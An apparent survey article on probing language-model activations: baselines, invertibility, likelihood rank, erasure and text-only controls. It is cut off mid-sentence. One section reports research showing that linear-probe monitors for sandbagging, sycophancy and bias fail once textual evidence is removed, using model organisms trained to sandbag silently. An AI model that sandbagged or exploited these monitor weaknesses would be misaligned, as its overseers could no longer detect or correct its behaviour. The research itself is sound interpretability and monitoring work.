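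Accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, it was no better than the unigram baseline at any layer in any of the three models. Without the baseline, the remaining accuracy could have been mistaken for weak evidence that the models encode future tokens.

Probes did better on rhyming couplets, where a model given a first line ending in "fright" might end the second with "night". The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes on general text predicted a token eight places ahead. The signal grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break over the next position rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

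But these probes may only be detecting information about earlier words. If attention copies "fright" to the line break, a probe there can narrow down the rhyme even if the model hasn't chosen a word. Ma and Rui raise this possibility. When they replaced the vector at the line break with one from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme accordingly. Probes could read rhyme information at the line break in the other models, but those models evidently didn't use it there.

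### Recoverable in principle

None of these failures means that the information is gone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different inputs almost never give the same vector at the last position. The proof considers the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

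Every operation in a typical transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in such a set. So to show that two texts almost surely get different vectors, it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the vectors differ. If the texts first differ at an earlier position, one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to that position and copy its token. The result still holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on a set of measure zero.

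They also compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 real texts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

The theorem holds for both trained and untrained models. It should also hold for the reset network, since reordering weights can't turn a spread-out distribution into a concentrated one. In exact arithmetic, the reset network's last vector therefore determines whether the text contained "true" or "false", even if a linear probe performs badly.

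A linear probe can fail to recover a feature even when the hidden state determines it. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and store both in the single number h = a + 0.001b. The four possible values of h are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so h determines both features. A linear probe on one number is a threshold. A threshold at 0.5 classifies a perfectly, but as h increases, b alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, so no threshold gets more than three of the four values right.

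Nikolaou and colleagues recover texts exactly with an algorithm that uses the vectors at all positions. It finds the first token by trying candidates until the model reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later token. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials. Gradients guide the search to make it faster. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. With only the last vector, trying every 20-token text would take about 10⁹⁴ trials, and the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

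*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. The standard for probes is stricter because the inverse must also be linear and learnable from a few thousand examples.

The experiment on future tokens shows how far apart these standards are. Ma and Rui's models always generated the most likely next token, so the text up to any point determined the token eight places later. By the theorem, the vector at that point determines the text and therefore the later token, but the linear probes predicted that token no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

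Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe never fails because information is missing. They are right, but this makes a probe's success less informative as evidence that a token is present, because every earlier token is present in every network. A probe can measure how accessible a token is, which depends on the training, the position and the layer.

### Baselines for an identity probe

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on balanced pairs such as "true" and "false". For a probe that chooses from the whole vocabulary, the baseline is the accuracy achieved by always naming the most common tokens, as in Ma and Rui's test.

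One baseline is the same probe trained only on the embedding of the token at the probe's position. If the target is that token, this baseline is close to perfect, and later layers can only match it. If the target is an earlier token, the baseline shows how well the current token alone predicts it. For instance, if the current token is "York", the previous one is probably "New". Klafka and Ettinger used GloVe vectors for this purpose.

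A probe may predict a token partly from its position, because some tokens occur mainly at certain places and even an untrained transformer's activations carry information about position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) showed this for a random, frozen model without positional embeddings, the vectors that normally tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Attention in such a model roughly averages over the tokens so far, and an average of 100 independent vectors varies only a tenth as much as a single vector, so the spread of the attention output depends on how many tokens came before. In 55% of the prompts used by Feucht and colleagues, the subject came first, so the token before it was always the special token that marks the start of a text. A probe could identify that token from its position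 alone, so they excluded those cases when they compared the first, middle and last tokens of a subject.

**An untrained model.** This baseline has to use the same texts, the same probe and the same distance between target and probe, because the result for one distance says little about another. For Marks's two inserted words, the expected scores are:

| Baseline | has_banana | has_true |
|---|---|---|
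| Token frequency | 50% | 50% |
| Embedding at the last position | 100% | 50% |
| Position | 50% | 50% |
| Untrained model | close to 100% | from near 50% to near 100%, depending on the length and variety of the text |

This assumes that each inserted word is a single token and that the experimenter chose the two words independently. For has_banana, the embedding alone gives the maximum score, so even a perfect score from LLaMA-2-13B is no evidence of learning. For has_true, the first three baselines are at chance, and only the untrained model can show how much of the score comes from the architecture.

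## Likelihood rank of a token

A token's embedding doesn't depend on how likely the token was, so a model can represent that a token was unlikely only by comparing the token with its prediction from the previous position. The architecture limits how much of that prediction is available for the comparison.

### Comparing a token with the earlier prediction

Let h be the final vector at position t − 1, after the last normalisation, and let u_v be the row of the output matrix for token v. The model's score for v is the dot product u_v·h, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token x then arrives at position t, its surprisal is

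s = −ln p(x) = ln Σ_v exp(u_v·h) − u_x·h

and its likelihood rank is one plus the number of tokens whose score is higher than u_x·h.

Surprisal can be computed from one dot product between the new token and the old vector, plus a term that depends only on the old vector, while computing rank requires comparing the token with every other token in LLaMA-2-13B's vocabulary of 32,000. So if a model keeps any record of how unexpected a token was, that record is more likely to resemble surprisal, and a probe for rank would have to rely on it.

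The two ranks in Marks's run with generated text constrain surprisal only loosely. The token ranked hundredth has a probability of at most 1/100, since 99 others are at least as probable, so its surprisal is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The top-ranked token's surprisal is close to zero in a context with only one sensible continuation, but 3.0 nats if that token has a probability of 5%.

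The dot product u_x·h is an interaction between the token and the context, like an XOR. A linear probe can't detect whether the two match from a vector that merely adds "the token is 'stove'" to "the context calls for something in a kitchen", so the model has to compute the match. It could do this with attention, because an attention score is a dot product between a query from the new token's position and a key from an earlier one. If a head's query encodes the new token and its key encodes the predicted tokens, the head puts more weight on the earlier position when they match, which changes its output. Training could plausibly favour this, since a surprising token can signal a typo or a change of topic.

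### How much of the prediction a later position can use

Attention in layer ℓ reads the residual streams of earlier positions after ℓ − 1 layers. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, so even the last layer reads an earlier prediction without its final update. The finished prediction can affect later positions only through the token selected from it, so it has no effect on them if an experimenter inserts a different token.

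A probe at layer 14 has much less to work with. In the run with generated text, the ranked token stood two places before the end, so the model predicted it from three places before the end. If Marks read layer 14 again, as in the city experiment, information about the match could have reached the last position in two ways:

- The model compares token and prediction at the ranked token's position. It has to finish by layer 13, so that attention in layer 14 can carry the result to the end. Layer 13 reads the prediction after 12 layers.
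- Attention in layer 14 brings both the token's identity and the prediction, now 13 layers deep, to the last position, and the feed-forward part of the same layer compares them.

Either way, the comparison uses a prediction that has passed through at most 13 of the model's 40 layers. Recomputing the prediction at a later position would not remove this limit, because that computation would have to fit into the same 14 layers.

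Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how specific such partial predictions are. They ran six models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 1,024 passages of web text and saved the vector at the last position after every layer. For each passage and layer, they compared the current vector's distance to its own final vector with its distances to the final vectors of the other 1,023 passages. In all six models, from the first layer on, the current vector was closer to its own final vector than to the average alternative. But many individual alternatives were even closer. By Euclidean distance, five of the models had hundreds of these closer alternatives over much of their depth.

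A simple model in the paper explains how the current vector can be closer to its own final vector than to the average alternative, even though many alternatives are closer still. Suppose the alternatives point in random directions in D dimensions, and the current vector has a cosine similarity of a with its own final vector. The share of alternatives that are closer is then about 1 − Φ(a√D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 2,500 and a = 0.01, 31% of the alternatives, or 316 of 1,023, are closer than the final vector. At a = 0.06, only one or two are. By cosine distance, some alternatives also became closer than the final vector at a later layer, including some that had never been closer before, so an early prediction is not always a less precise version of the final one.

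A rough prediction may still be enough to tell rank 1 from rank 100. In the kettle example, "stove" had a probability of 0.46 and "table" 0.21. If the hundredth token has a probability of 0.0004, the score of "stove" is 0.8 nats above that of "table" and 7.0 above that of the hundredth token. If the early layers estimate these differences with a random error of 2 nats, they rank "stove" above "table" only 65% of the time, but above the hundredth token more than 99.9% of the time. The depth constraint therefore rules out an exact record of rank at layer 14, but not a coarse signal that a token fits badly. If this signal exists but is weak, it should become easier to read in later layers. Training the same probe at every layer would test this.

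### The "likely" dataset as a contrast to truth

Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset contains 10,000 passages that end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. They originally built it to rule out the objection that their truth probes might only detect how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable text than false ones.

False statements are sometimes more likely than true ones. After "China is not a country in", LLaMA-13B's top prediction is "Asia", which makes the statement false. The model also gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". Likelihood and truth are negatively correlated in the datasets of negated statements about cities and translations, and roughly uncorrelated in those comparing numbers.

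Probes trained on the "likely" dataset beat chance on some true/false datasets but did poorly overall, especially on negated statements and number comparisons. By contrast, probes trained on number comparisons alone classified Spanish–English translations with at least 92% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly encode something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

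The comparison is indirect because the datasets end in different kinds of tokens. In the "likely" dataset, the probe is applied to the ranked token itself, so it can use that token's identity. In the true/false datasets, the last token is always a full stop, so whatever a "likely" probe has learned about which tokens tend to rank first adds the same amount to every score and cannot help separate true statements from false ones. A probe that relied mostly on token identity would therefore transfer poorly, whether or not the truth probes detect plausibility.

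Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the activations while the model judged translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect. In the false-to-true column, 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. A mass-mean probe is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The results for LLaMA-2-13B were:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
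|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| cities | logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| "likely" | mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| cities and negations | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.95 |

They say the "likely" probes have much smaller effects than the corresponding truth probes. That is right for logistic regression. But when used to turn false into true, the mass-mean direction from "likely" has 88% of the effect of the mass-mean direction from cities, and about three times the effect of the logistic regression direction from cities.

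One possible reason is that the model has a general signal for whether a token fits its context, which a wrong translation would also trigger. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it used only translations without "not", where the correct word is presumably also the more likely one. Repeating it on the negated translations would separate correctness from likelihood.

### What token identity gives away

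A probe for rank can score well without any information about the prediction, because different kinds of token tend to rank first and hundredth. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 texts for each label, and the ranked tokens are distributed as follows (the counts are invented):

| Kind of token | Ranked first | Ranked hundredth | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and line breaks | 200 | 20 | first | 200 |
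| Common words such as "the" and "of" | 350 | 100 | first | 350 |
| Fragments that finish a word, such as "ing" | 200 | 80 | first | 200 |
| All other tokens | 250 | 800 | hundredth | 800 |

Guessing from the kind of token alone is right for 1,550 of the 2,000 texts, or 77.5%. In general, the best accuracy from identity is

a = ½ Σ_v max(P(v | first), P(v | hundredth))

where the sum runs over individual tokens. Splitting the four groups into individual tokens can only raise this figure.

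Word fragments provide a second cue. In LLaMA-2's tokenisation, for example, "n", "ort" and "he" are often followed by "astern" to complete "northeastern", and the hundredth-ranked candidate usually breaks the word. A probe with access to the last two tokens could detect many such breaks. Such a probe would use context, but only in the way a table of common token pairs does.

The entropy of a context measures how spread out the model's prediction is. It can't predict the label if the experimenter assigns the two labels at random, but it affects how far apart the labels are in surprisal. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the hundredth has one in ten million, their surprisals are 0.01 and 16.1 nats. If the probabilities are 5% and 0.2%, the surprisals are 3.0 and 6.2 nats. A probe's average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of contexts, and two datasets with the same ranks can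 differ in difficulty.

Filtering can reintroduce a difference between the contexts. Marks and Tegmark discarded passages that contained special tokens. If these included passages whose last token was special, then contexts where the model's most likely next token was the end-of-text token would remain only with the label "hundredth".

A network with its weights reset to random values helps estimate how much of a rank probe's score comes from token identity, because the network's scrambled predictions give the probe no useful information about rank. If the probe scores 75% on the reset network and 80% on the trained model, most of its success doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

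This estimate will often be too low. In Marks's run, the ranked token was two positions before the probed one, and an untrained network may carry little information about it that far. The experimenter should therefore also probe the reset network at the ranked token's own position. Even there, the probe has to learn about each token separately if the shuffling has destroyed the similarities between embeddings. Many tokens ranked hundredth are rare and may occur only once or never in 8,000 training texts. The trained model may represent rare words similarly, which would let the probe classify a word it has never seen. The gap between the two models would then reflect both this better generalisation from token identity and any real comparison with the prediction.

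### Matching tokens across ranks

A better control balances each token across the two ranks. The experimenter generates many passages, records the tokens ranked first and hundredth for each, and keeps equal numbers of each token at both ranks. If "water" ranks first in 40 passages and hundredth in 12, she keeps 12 examples at each rank. Every token is then equally common under both labels, so a probe that uses only token identity gets 50% accuracy.

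If identity predicts the label with accuracy a in the original data, the formula above implies that matching keeps a share 2(1 − a) of the examples. With the invented counts, she would keep 45% if she matched only the four kinds of token, and less once she matches individual tokens. The matched set is also skewed towards moderately common tokens, because many rare ones never rank first.

Matching tokens doesn't prevent a probe from combining a token's general frequency with some general property of the context. To control for both, she can look for pairs of contexts in which two tokens swap ranks:

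| Context | "stove" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| She put the kettle on the | first | about hundredth |
| The cows in the meadow ate the | about hundredth | first |

Exact swaps are rare, so ranks from, say, 80 to 120 would be acceptable. A probe that uses only the token or only the context scores 50%. The labels follow an XOR pattern, so the score to beat is 75%. A higher score on held-out blocks requires information about whether the token fits the context.

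The training/test split of such a balanced dataset should keep all four texts in a block together and draw the training and test blocks from separately generated passages. Otherwise the exact balance can push accuracy below 50%, as it did for the city statements.

Mudarisov and colleagues ran a similar control on their distance measurements. For each of 50 frequent tokens, they collected 40 passages ending in that token, then compared each passage with the 39 others and with 39 passages ending in different tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, after the first layer, 36% of the alternatives with the same last token were closer to the current vector than its own final vector was, compared with 6% of those with different last tokens. In Gemma-7B the figures were 25% and 6%. In all six models, the current vector still tended to be closer to its own final vector than to the alternatives, but this tendency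 was much weaker than the comparison with different last tokens had suggested.

### Regressing log-probability on hidden states

Researchers can also skip rank and predict the log-probability itself. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this as part of a study of whether models distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and trained it on sentences from news text and old books. The evaluation data came from three collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains:

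| Model | Layer | R², every token | R², last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 of 26 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18 of 42 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14 of 32 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

These values show that vectors in the early and middle layers carry a lot of information about how probable the text has been so far. They don't show that the vectors record the probability of the current token, because the regression predicts a running average:

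m_t = (1/t) Σ ln p(x_i | earlier tokens), over i ≤ t

The newest token contributes only 1/t of the average over t tokens. Replacing a top-ranked token with the hundredth-ranked one, a difference of 7 nats, shifts the average by 0.35 nats after 20 tokens and by 0.07 after 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token averages had a variance of 1.29, so an R² of 0.65 leaves a typical error of √(0.35 × 1.29), or about 0.67 nats. The regression could therefore reach this R² without distinguishing whether any single token ranked first or hundredth.

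Some of the R² probably also comes from two simpler cues, sentence length and word frequency. Wang and colleagues note that both affect a sentence's probability, and even an untrained network preserves some information about them. They report R² only for trained models, so the share that requires training is unknown. Predicting only the current token's surprisal, in both a trained and a reset network, would more directly test whether models register unlikely tokens.

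Their main experiment is more relevant to inserted tokens. They corrupted sentences by inserting one to five random words, deleting words, or shuffling five consecutive words, and trained linear probes on the vector at the last token to tell corrupted sentences from intact ones. They also trained probes on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with subtle grammatical errors such as "The cats licked itself", and tested them on the corrupted and intact sentences. These probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models. They had never been trained on sentences with random insertions, so they can't have learned which words the corruption procedure tends to insert.

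A misplaced word can therefore leave a trace that a linear probe can detect several tokens later. But the trace seems to reflect grammar more than likelihood. Scores from the probes trained on corrupted sentences had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with log-probability. On pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical, the probes did worse than the model's own probabilities. A random word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, but the model's hundredth most likely token often leaves it odd but well formed, as in "She put the kettle on the grass". This may make the rank label hard for a probe to recover, even in a model whose activations clearly reflect a random insertion.

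### Rank and distance between final states

Mudarisov and colleagues also related rank to geometry more directly. For each passage, they ordered all possible next tokens by probability. For the token at rank k, they found other passages in which that token ranked first and measured the distance between those passages' final vectors and the original's. In the kettle example, they would compare the vector after "She put the kettle on the" with vectors from passages where the top-ranked token is "table" (rank 2 in the original), then "counter" (rank 3), and so on.

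Cosine distance tended to increase with rank in all six models. With Euclidean distance, the trend was significant in four models but not in Gemma-2B (p = 0.63) or Qwen2.5-1.5B (p = 0.11). Cosine distance is probably the more relevant measure because it ignores vector length, which final normalisation also removes before the model computes its scores.

The output matrix should produce some trend like this, because a vector that gives "table" a high score has a large dot product with the row for "table", and so do the vectors of passages that predict "table" first. Distance is also only a rough guide to the prediction. Its correlation with the difference between two passages' output distributions was weakest in Mistral-7B, at 0.25, and strongest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 0.63. The averages at different ranks come from different passages, since a token counts only if it ranks first for another passage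 in the sample.

This result shows that the geometry at the position where the model predicts the next token partly reflects the order of the candidates. But a probe for the rank of an inserted token reads a later position, which may retain none of this information.

### Inserted words and prefilled answers

A model's behaviour can also show that a token was unexpected. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this by replacing words while models were writing. Each of 19 open-weight models answered 100 factual questions, and every time it wrote "the", a program substituted another word, such as "scarf" or "hammock". The substitutes were 100 such words and the phrase "Mandela effect", giving 10,100 trials per model. The models always chose their most likely token, so the program replaced a top-ranked token with one that was usually very improbable.

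Three language models then judged by majority vote whether the answer remarked on the odd word, and whether it derailed by becoming incoherent or fixating on that word. Cetoli also measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each substitution and subtracted the average for an untouched answer to the same question. Some of the results were:

| Model | Remarked on the word | Derailed | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
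|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 83% | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 0.06 |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, but the size of the rise doesn't predict how often a model remarks on the word (the correlation is about −0.2). Fewer than 0.1% of all answers stated that a word had been replaced. Answers that did comment on the word usually gave a made-up explanation instead. For example, after the program inserted "Rowboat", Qwen2.5-72B produced an apology stating that it had meant to write "That's all!".

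The rise in surprisal does not establish Cetoli's conclusion that every model registers the substitution internally. The measurement covers only the tokens after the inserted word. Almost anything could follow "The capital of scarf", so the predictions would become less certain even in a model that stored no information about how unlikely "scarf" had been. The comparison also favours a rise because the eight tokens after "the" often begin with a noun, which may be harder to predict than the average token of an answer, with or without a substitution. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough test would continue the untouched text from each point of substitution.

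In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic tested whether Claude models refer back to their earlier activations when they judge a word. Lindsey showed the models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to give that word, the models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

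The model could arrive at this answer by working out what it would have said from the text alone, or by using the prediction it had formed before the word appeared. To distinguish these, Lindsey added a vector for the filled-in word, such as "bread", to the activations at positions before that word, across 50 combinations of sentence and word. The models then disowned the word less often, most clearly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the vector after the word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when the vector was added slightly past the middle of the network.

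This is causal evidence that the model uses earlier activations to judge whether a word was intended, which the benchmark with replaced words can't provide. The best layer also fits the depth constraint, because a vector from the middle layers is available to later positions with many layers left to process it. But adding "bread" to the earlier activations may also make bread part of what the sentence appears to be about, which would make "bread" seem more natural even if the model worked out its answer afresh from the altered activations. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between the raw text and a finished intention.

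The models in these tests were asked directly about the word after it appeared, and they may have made the comparison only then, when attention could retrieve both the word and the earlier activations. If so, a probe at the word itself would fail to detect rank, even in a model that reliably disowns the word when asked. To check this, an experimenter could train one probe at the inserted word and another at the end of the follow-up question, using the same tokens at both ranks.

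## Text-only baselines and interventions

A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the same texts and labels as the probe, but no activations. In the invented example for likelihood rank, a baseline that guessed from the kind of token alone was right for 77.5% of the texts. If a text-only baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model computed anything. Probing a reinitialised model also measures how well the text predicts the labels, but only using the information that the model's random layers preserve in a form the probe can use.

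### What the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed text-only baselines for four well-known probing studies. He calls the baseline the floor and the best score that anyone could reach from the full input the ceiling, and reports how much of the gap a probe closes:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the language models he set the ceiling to 1. The floor came from classifiers and regressions that saw only short sequences of letters or words. Some of the results were:

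| What the probe predicts | Measure | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Age of a chatbot's user | accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The spelling of a place name is surprisingly informative, but the probe for places worldwide still closes 77% of the gap. For New York City, borough names and numbers in the place names could account for the probe's whole score. The conversations in the age study were role-played to reveal the user's age, so they can't show whether the model represents it.

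Truth probes hold up well on the city statements. The text-only classifier scored 46% there, within the margin of error of guessing, so the probes weren't adding up cues from the wording. The classifier scored 99% on statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", presumably because a statement that starts with a high number is usually true.

That cue can also mislead a probe. Garg's classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The mass-mean probe on LLaMA-2-13B got 7% right in the same test, so it had evidently learned mostly which number was bigger. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the cue, and the 0.97 in the table comes from probes trained that way.

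### Monitors for hidden behaviour

Some developers want to use probes as monitors, to catch behaviour that a model's output doesn't reveal. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tests whether probes can do this for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In the usual evaluations, the text often contains evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asks for it or written reasoning that mentions it.

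Removing this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting, where guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers also trained "model organisms", models that show a behaviour but never put it into words. On the model organisms for bias, probes scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. On those for sandbagging, they scored 0.51, compared with 0.89.

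For sandbagging, the probe's score is no better than guessing, but the activations may still contain traces of the behaviour. A probe trained on texts with obvious evidence is unlikely to learn anything else, and a model trained to sandbag may do so by a different mechanism from one that follows an instruction. Training a new probe on filtered texts would better test what the activations contain. But a monitor has to work on cases unlike its training data, so the low scores count against using the probe as a monitor, whatever their cause.

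*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. After the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10. Reversing the probes' scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the probes still separated the two groups, but they now usually scored malicious requests as less malicious than harmless ones. This may be because the removal changed the two groups of texts differently. The paper's other test avoids this problem by using malicious and harmless requests that share the same vocabulary.

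### Verbal descriptions of activations

A classifier that counts words is the right baseline for testing whether a probe relies on wording, but it is too weak for methods meant to reveal more than a probe does. In verbalisation, a second language model receives activations from the model under study (the target) and answers questions about them in words. If verbalisation is supposed to reveal something that only the activations contain, it has to outperform a model that is given only the text and understands it as well as the target does.

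Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made that comparison for two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into the verbaliser's own computation. LIT inserts the vectors from all positions, after training the verbaliser to answer questions about such vectors. The questions covered six relations, such as a country and its currency. Target and verbaliser were copies of the same model, and the baseline was that model with the text and the question but no activations. The average accuracies were:

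| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method outperformed the text-only baseline. Because the baseline model has all of the target's knowledge, these questions can't show whether LIT uses that knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 activations. An ordinary Llama that answered from the reconstructed text also averaged 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

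To separate the two sources of knowledge, they taught the target model facts about invented people, such as each person's country and favourite food. When the countries and foods were also invented, both methods scored zero. This is a harsh test, because the verbaliser would have to produce names it had never seen.

In the opposite arrangement, the verbaliser had learned the facts and the target had not, so a faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained them. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes still scored 0.37 and LIT 0.27. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 0.35 and 0.24. Guessing probably contributes to all four scores, since each attribute had at most ten values and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. But the scores provide no evidence that the target's knowledge made a difference.

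A linear probe on the activations of a target that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25 on people it had not seen in training. These facts may therefore have been hard to read by any method, so the experiment gives less evidence about knowledge that a model represents more clearly. The models also had only about 8 billion parameters.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

If a probe outperforms a text-only baseline, this shows that the model contributed something, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One training set contained only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size had mixed tenses. The paper then probed both networks for tense on new sentences.

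In the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% after training on past-tense sentences and 82.4% after training on mixed ones. More complex networks and probes for singular and plural gave similar results.

Much of this accuracy came from word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% in the simplest network, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Whether the training sentences varied in tense again made almost no difference.

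They also built an artificial task in which a network decided whether two strings started with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was useless for the task, but probes detected it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training puts no particular pressure on a network to remove a useless feature if it has room to keep it.

### Erasing a direction and refitting the probe

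To find out whether a model uses a property, an experimenter can remove it from the activations and let the model continue. The simplest way is to remove the probe's own direction. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the new activation vector is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

A large drop in the model's accuracy then supposedly shows that it needs the property, and no drop that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the property is gone from h′. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this by training a new probe on the altered activations. He used small networks with four layers and 128 dimensions, in five architectures, on three tasks:

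- Parity: is the number of ones so far odd or even?
- S₃: which of the six possible orders are three objects in after a series of rearrangements?
- Dyck: how many brackets are currently open?

The new probes did about as well as the old ones, with accuracy changing by at most 0.02 in 58 of 60 cases. In the first layer of a transformer, accuracy on Dyck was 1.000 both before and after the removal. In the last layer of Mamba, a recurrent architecture, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988.

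Jiang explains this with an example in two dimensions. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the model's later layers read the first number, the model fails at its task even though y is still there. Its accuracy doesn't change if they read the second, even though the model depends on y completely. The drop in accuracy therefore shows only whether the model and the probe read the same copy.

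The same problem arises with whole components of a network. When several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing one may change nothing because the others compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination.

A better test is to remove the probe's direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. This procedure is known as iterative nullspace projection. It needs a control, because removing many directions does damage whichever ones they are. Jiang therefore also removed equally many random directions. The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance:

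| Task and network | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 32 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| S₃, transformer | 32 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity and S₃, removing a single direction never reduced accuracy by more than 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks barely used the information the probes decoded. The last row shows the limit of the method. Because 100 directions are most of a 128-dimensional space, removing that many at random already removes more than half of the network's accuracy above chance.

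Information that linear probes can read is harder to erase completely from larger models. When Jiang removed 256 probe directions from Pythia-160M after fine-tuning it on parity, the model lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance, compared with 0.02 for random directions. But in his pretrained models, erasure left no linear probe that beat chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

In a Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions after the last layer reduced the accuracy of newly trained probes to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. Jiang describes the parity as linearly undecodable at that point. However, if only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow, as is usual, then the output layer is nearly a linear probe, and it still decoded the parity. It seems more likely that training the new probes failed to find a direction that was still there. A new probe scoring at chance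 is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of erasure.

All these tests need a behaviour that depends on the property. Nobody has suggested one for has_alice XOR has_not in Marks's city statements, so there would be nothing to measure after the erasure.

### Othello-GPT

One small model, Othello-GPT, has gone through most of these checks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, without ever showing it a board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, compared with 93% before training.

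Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

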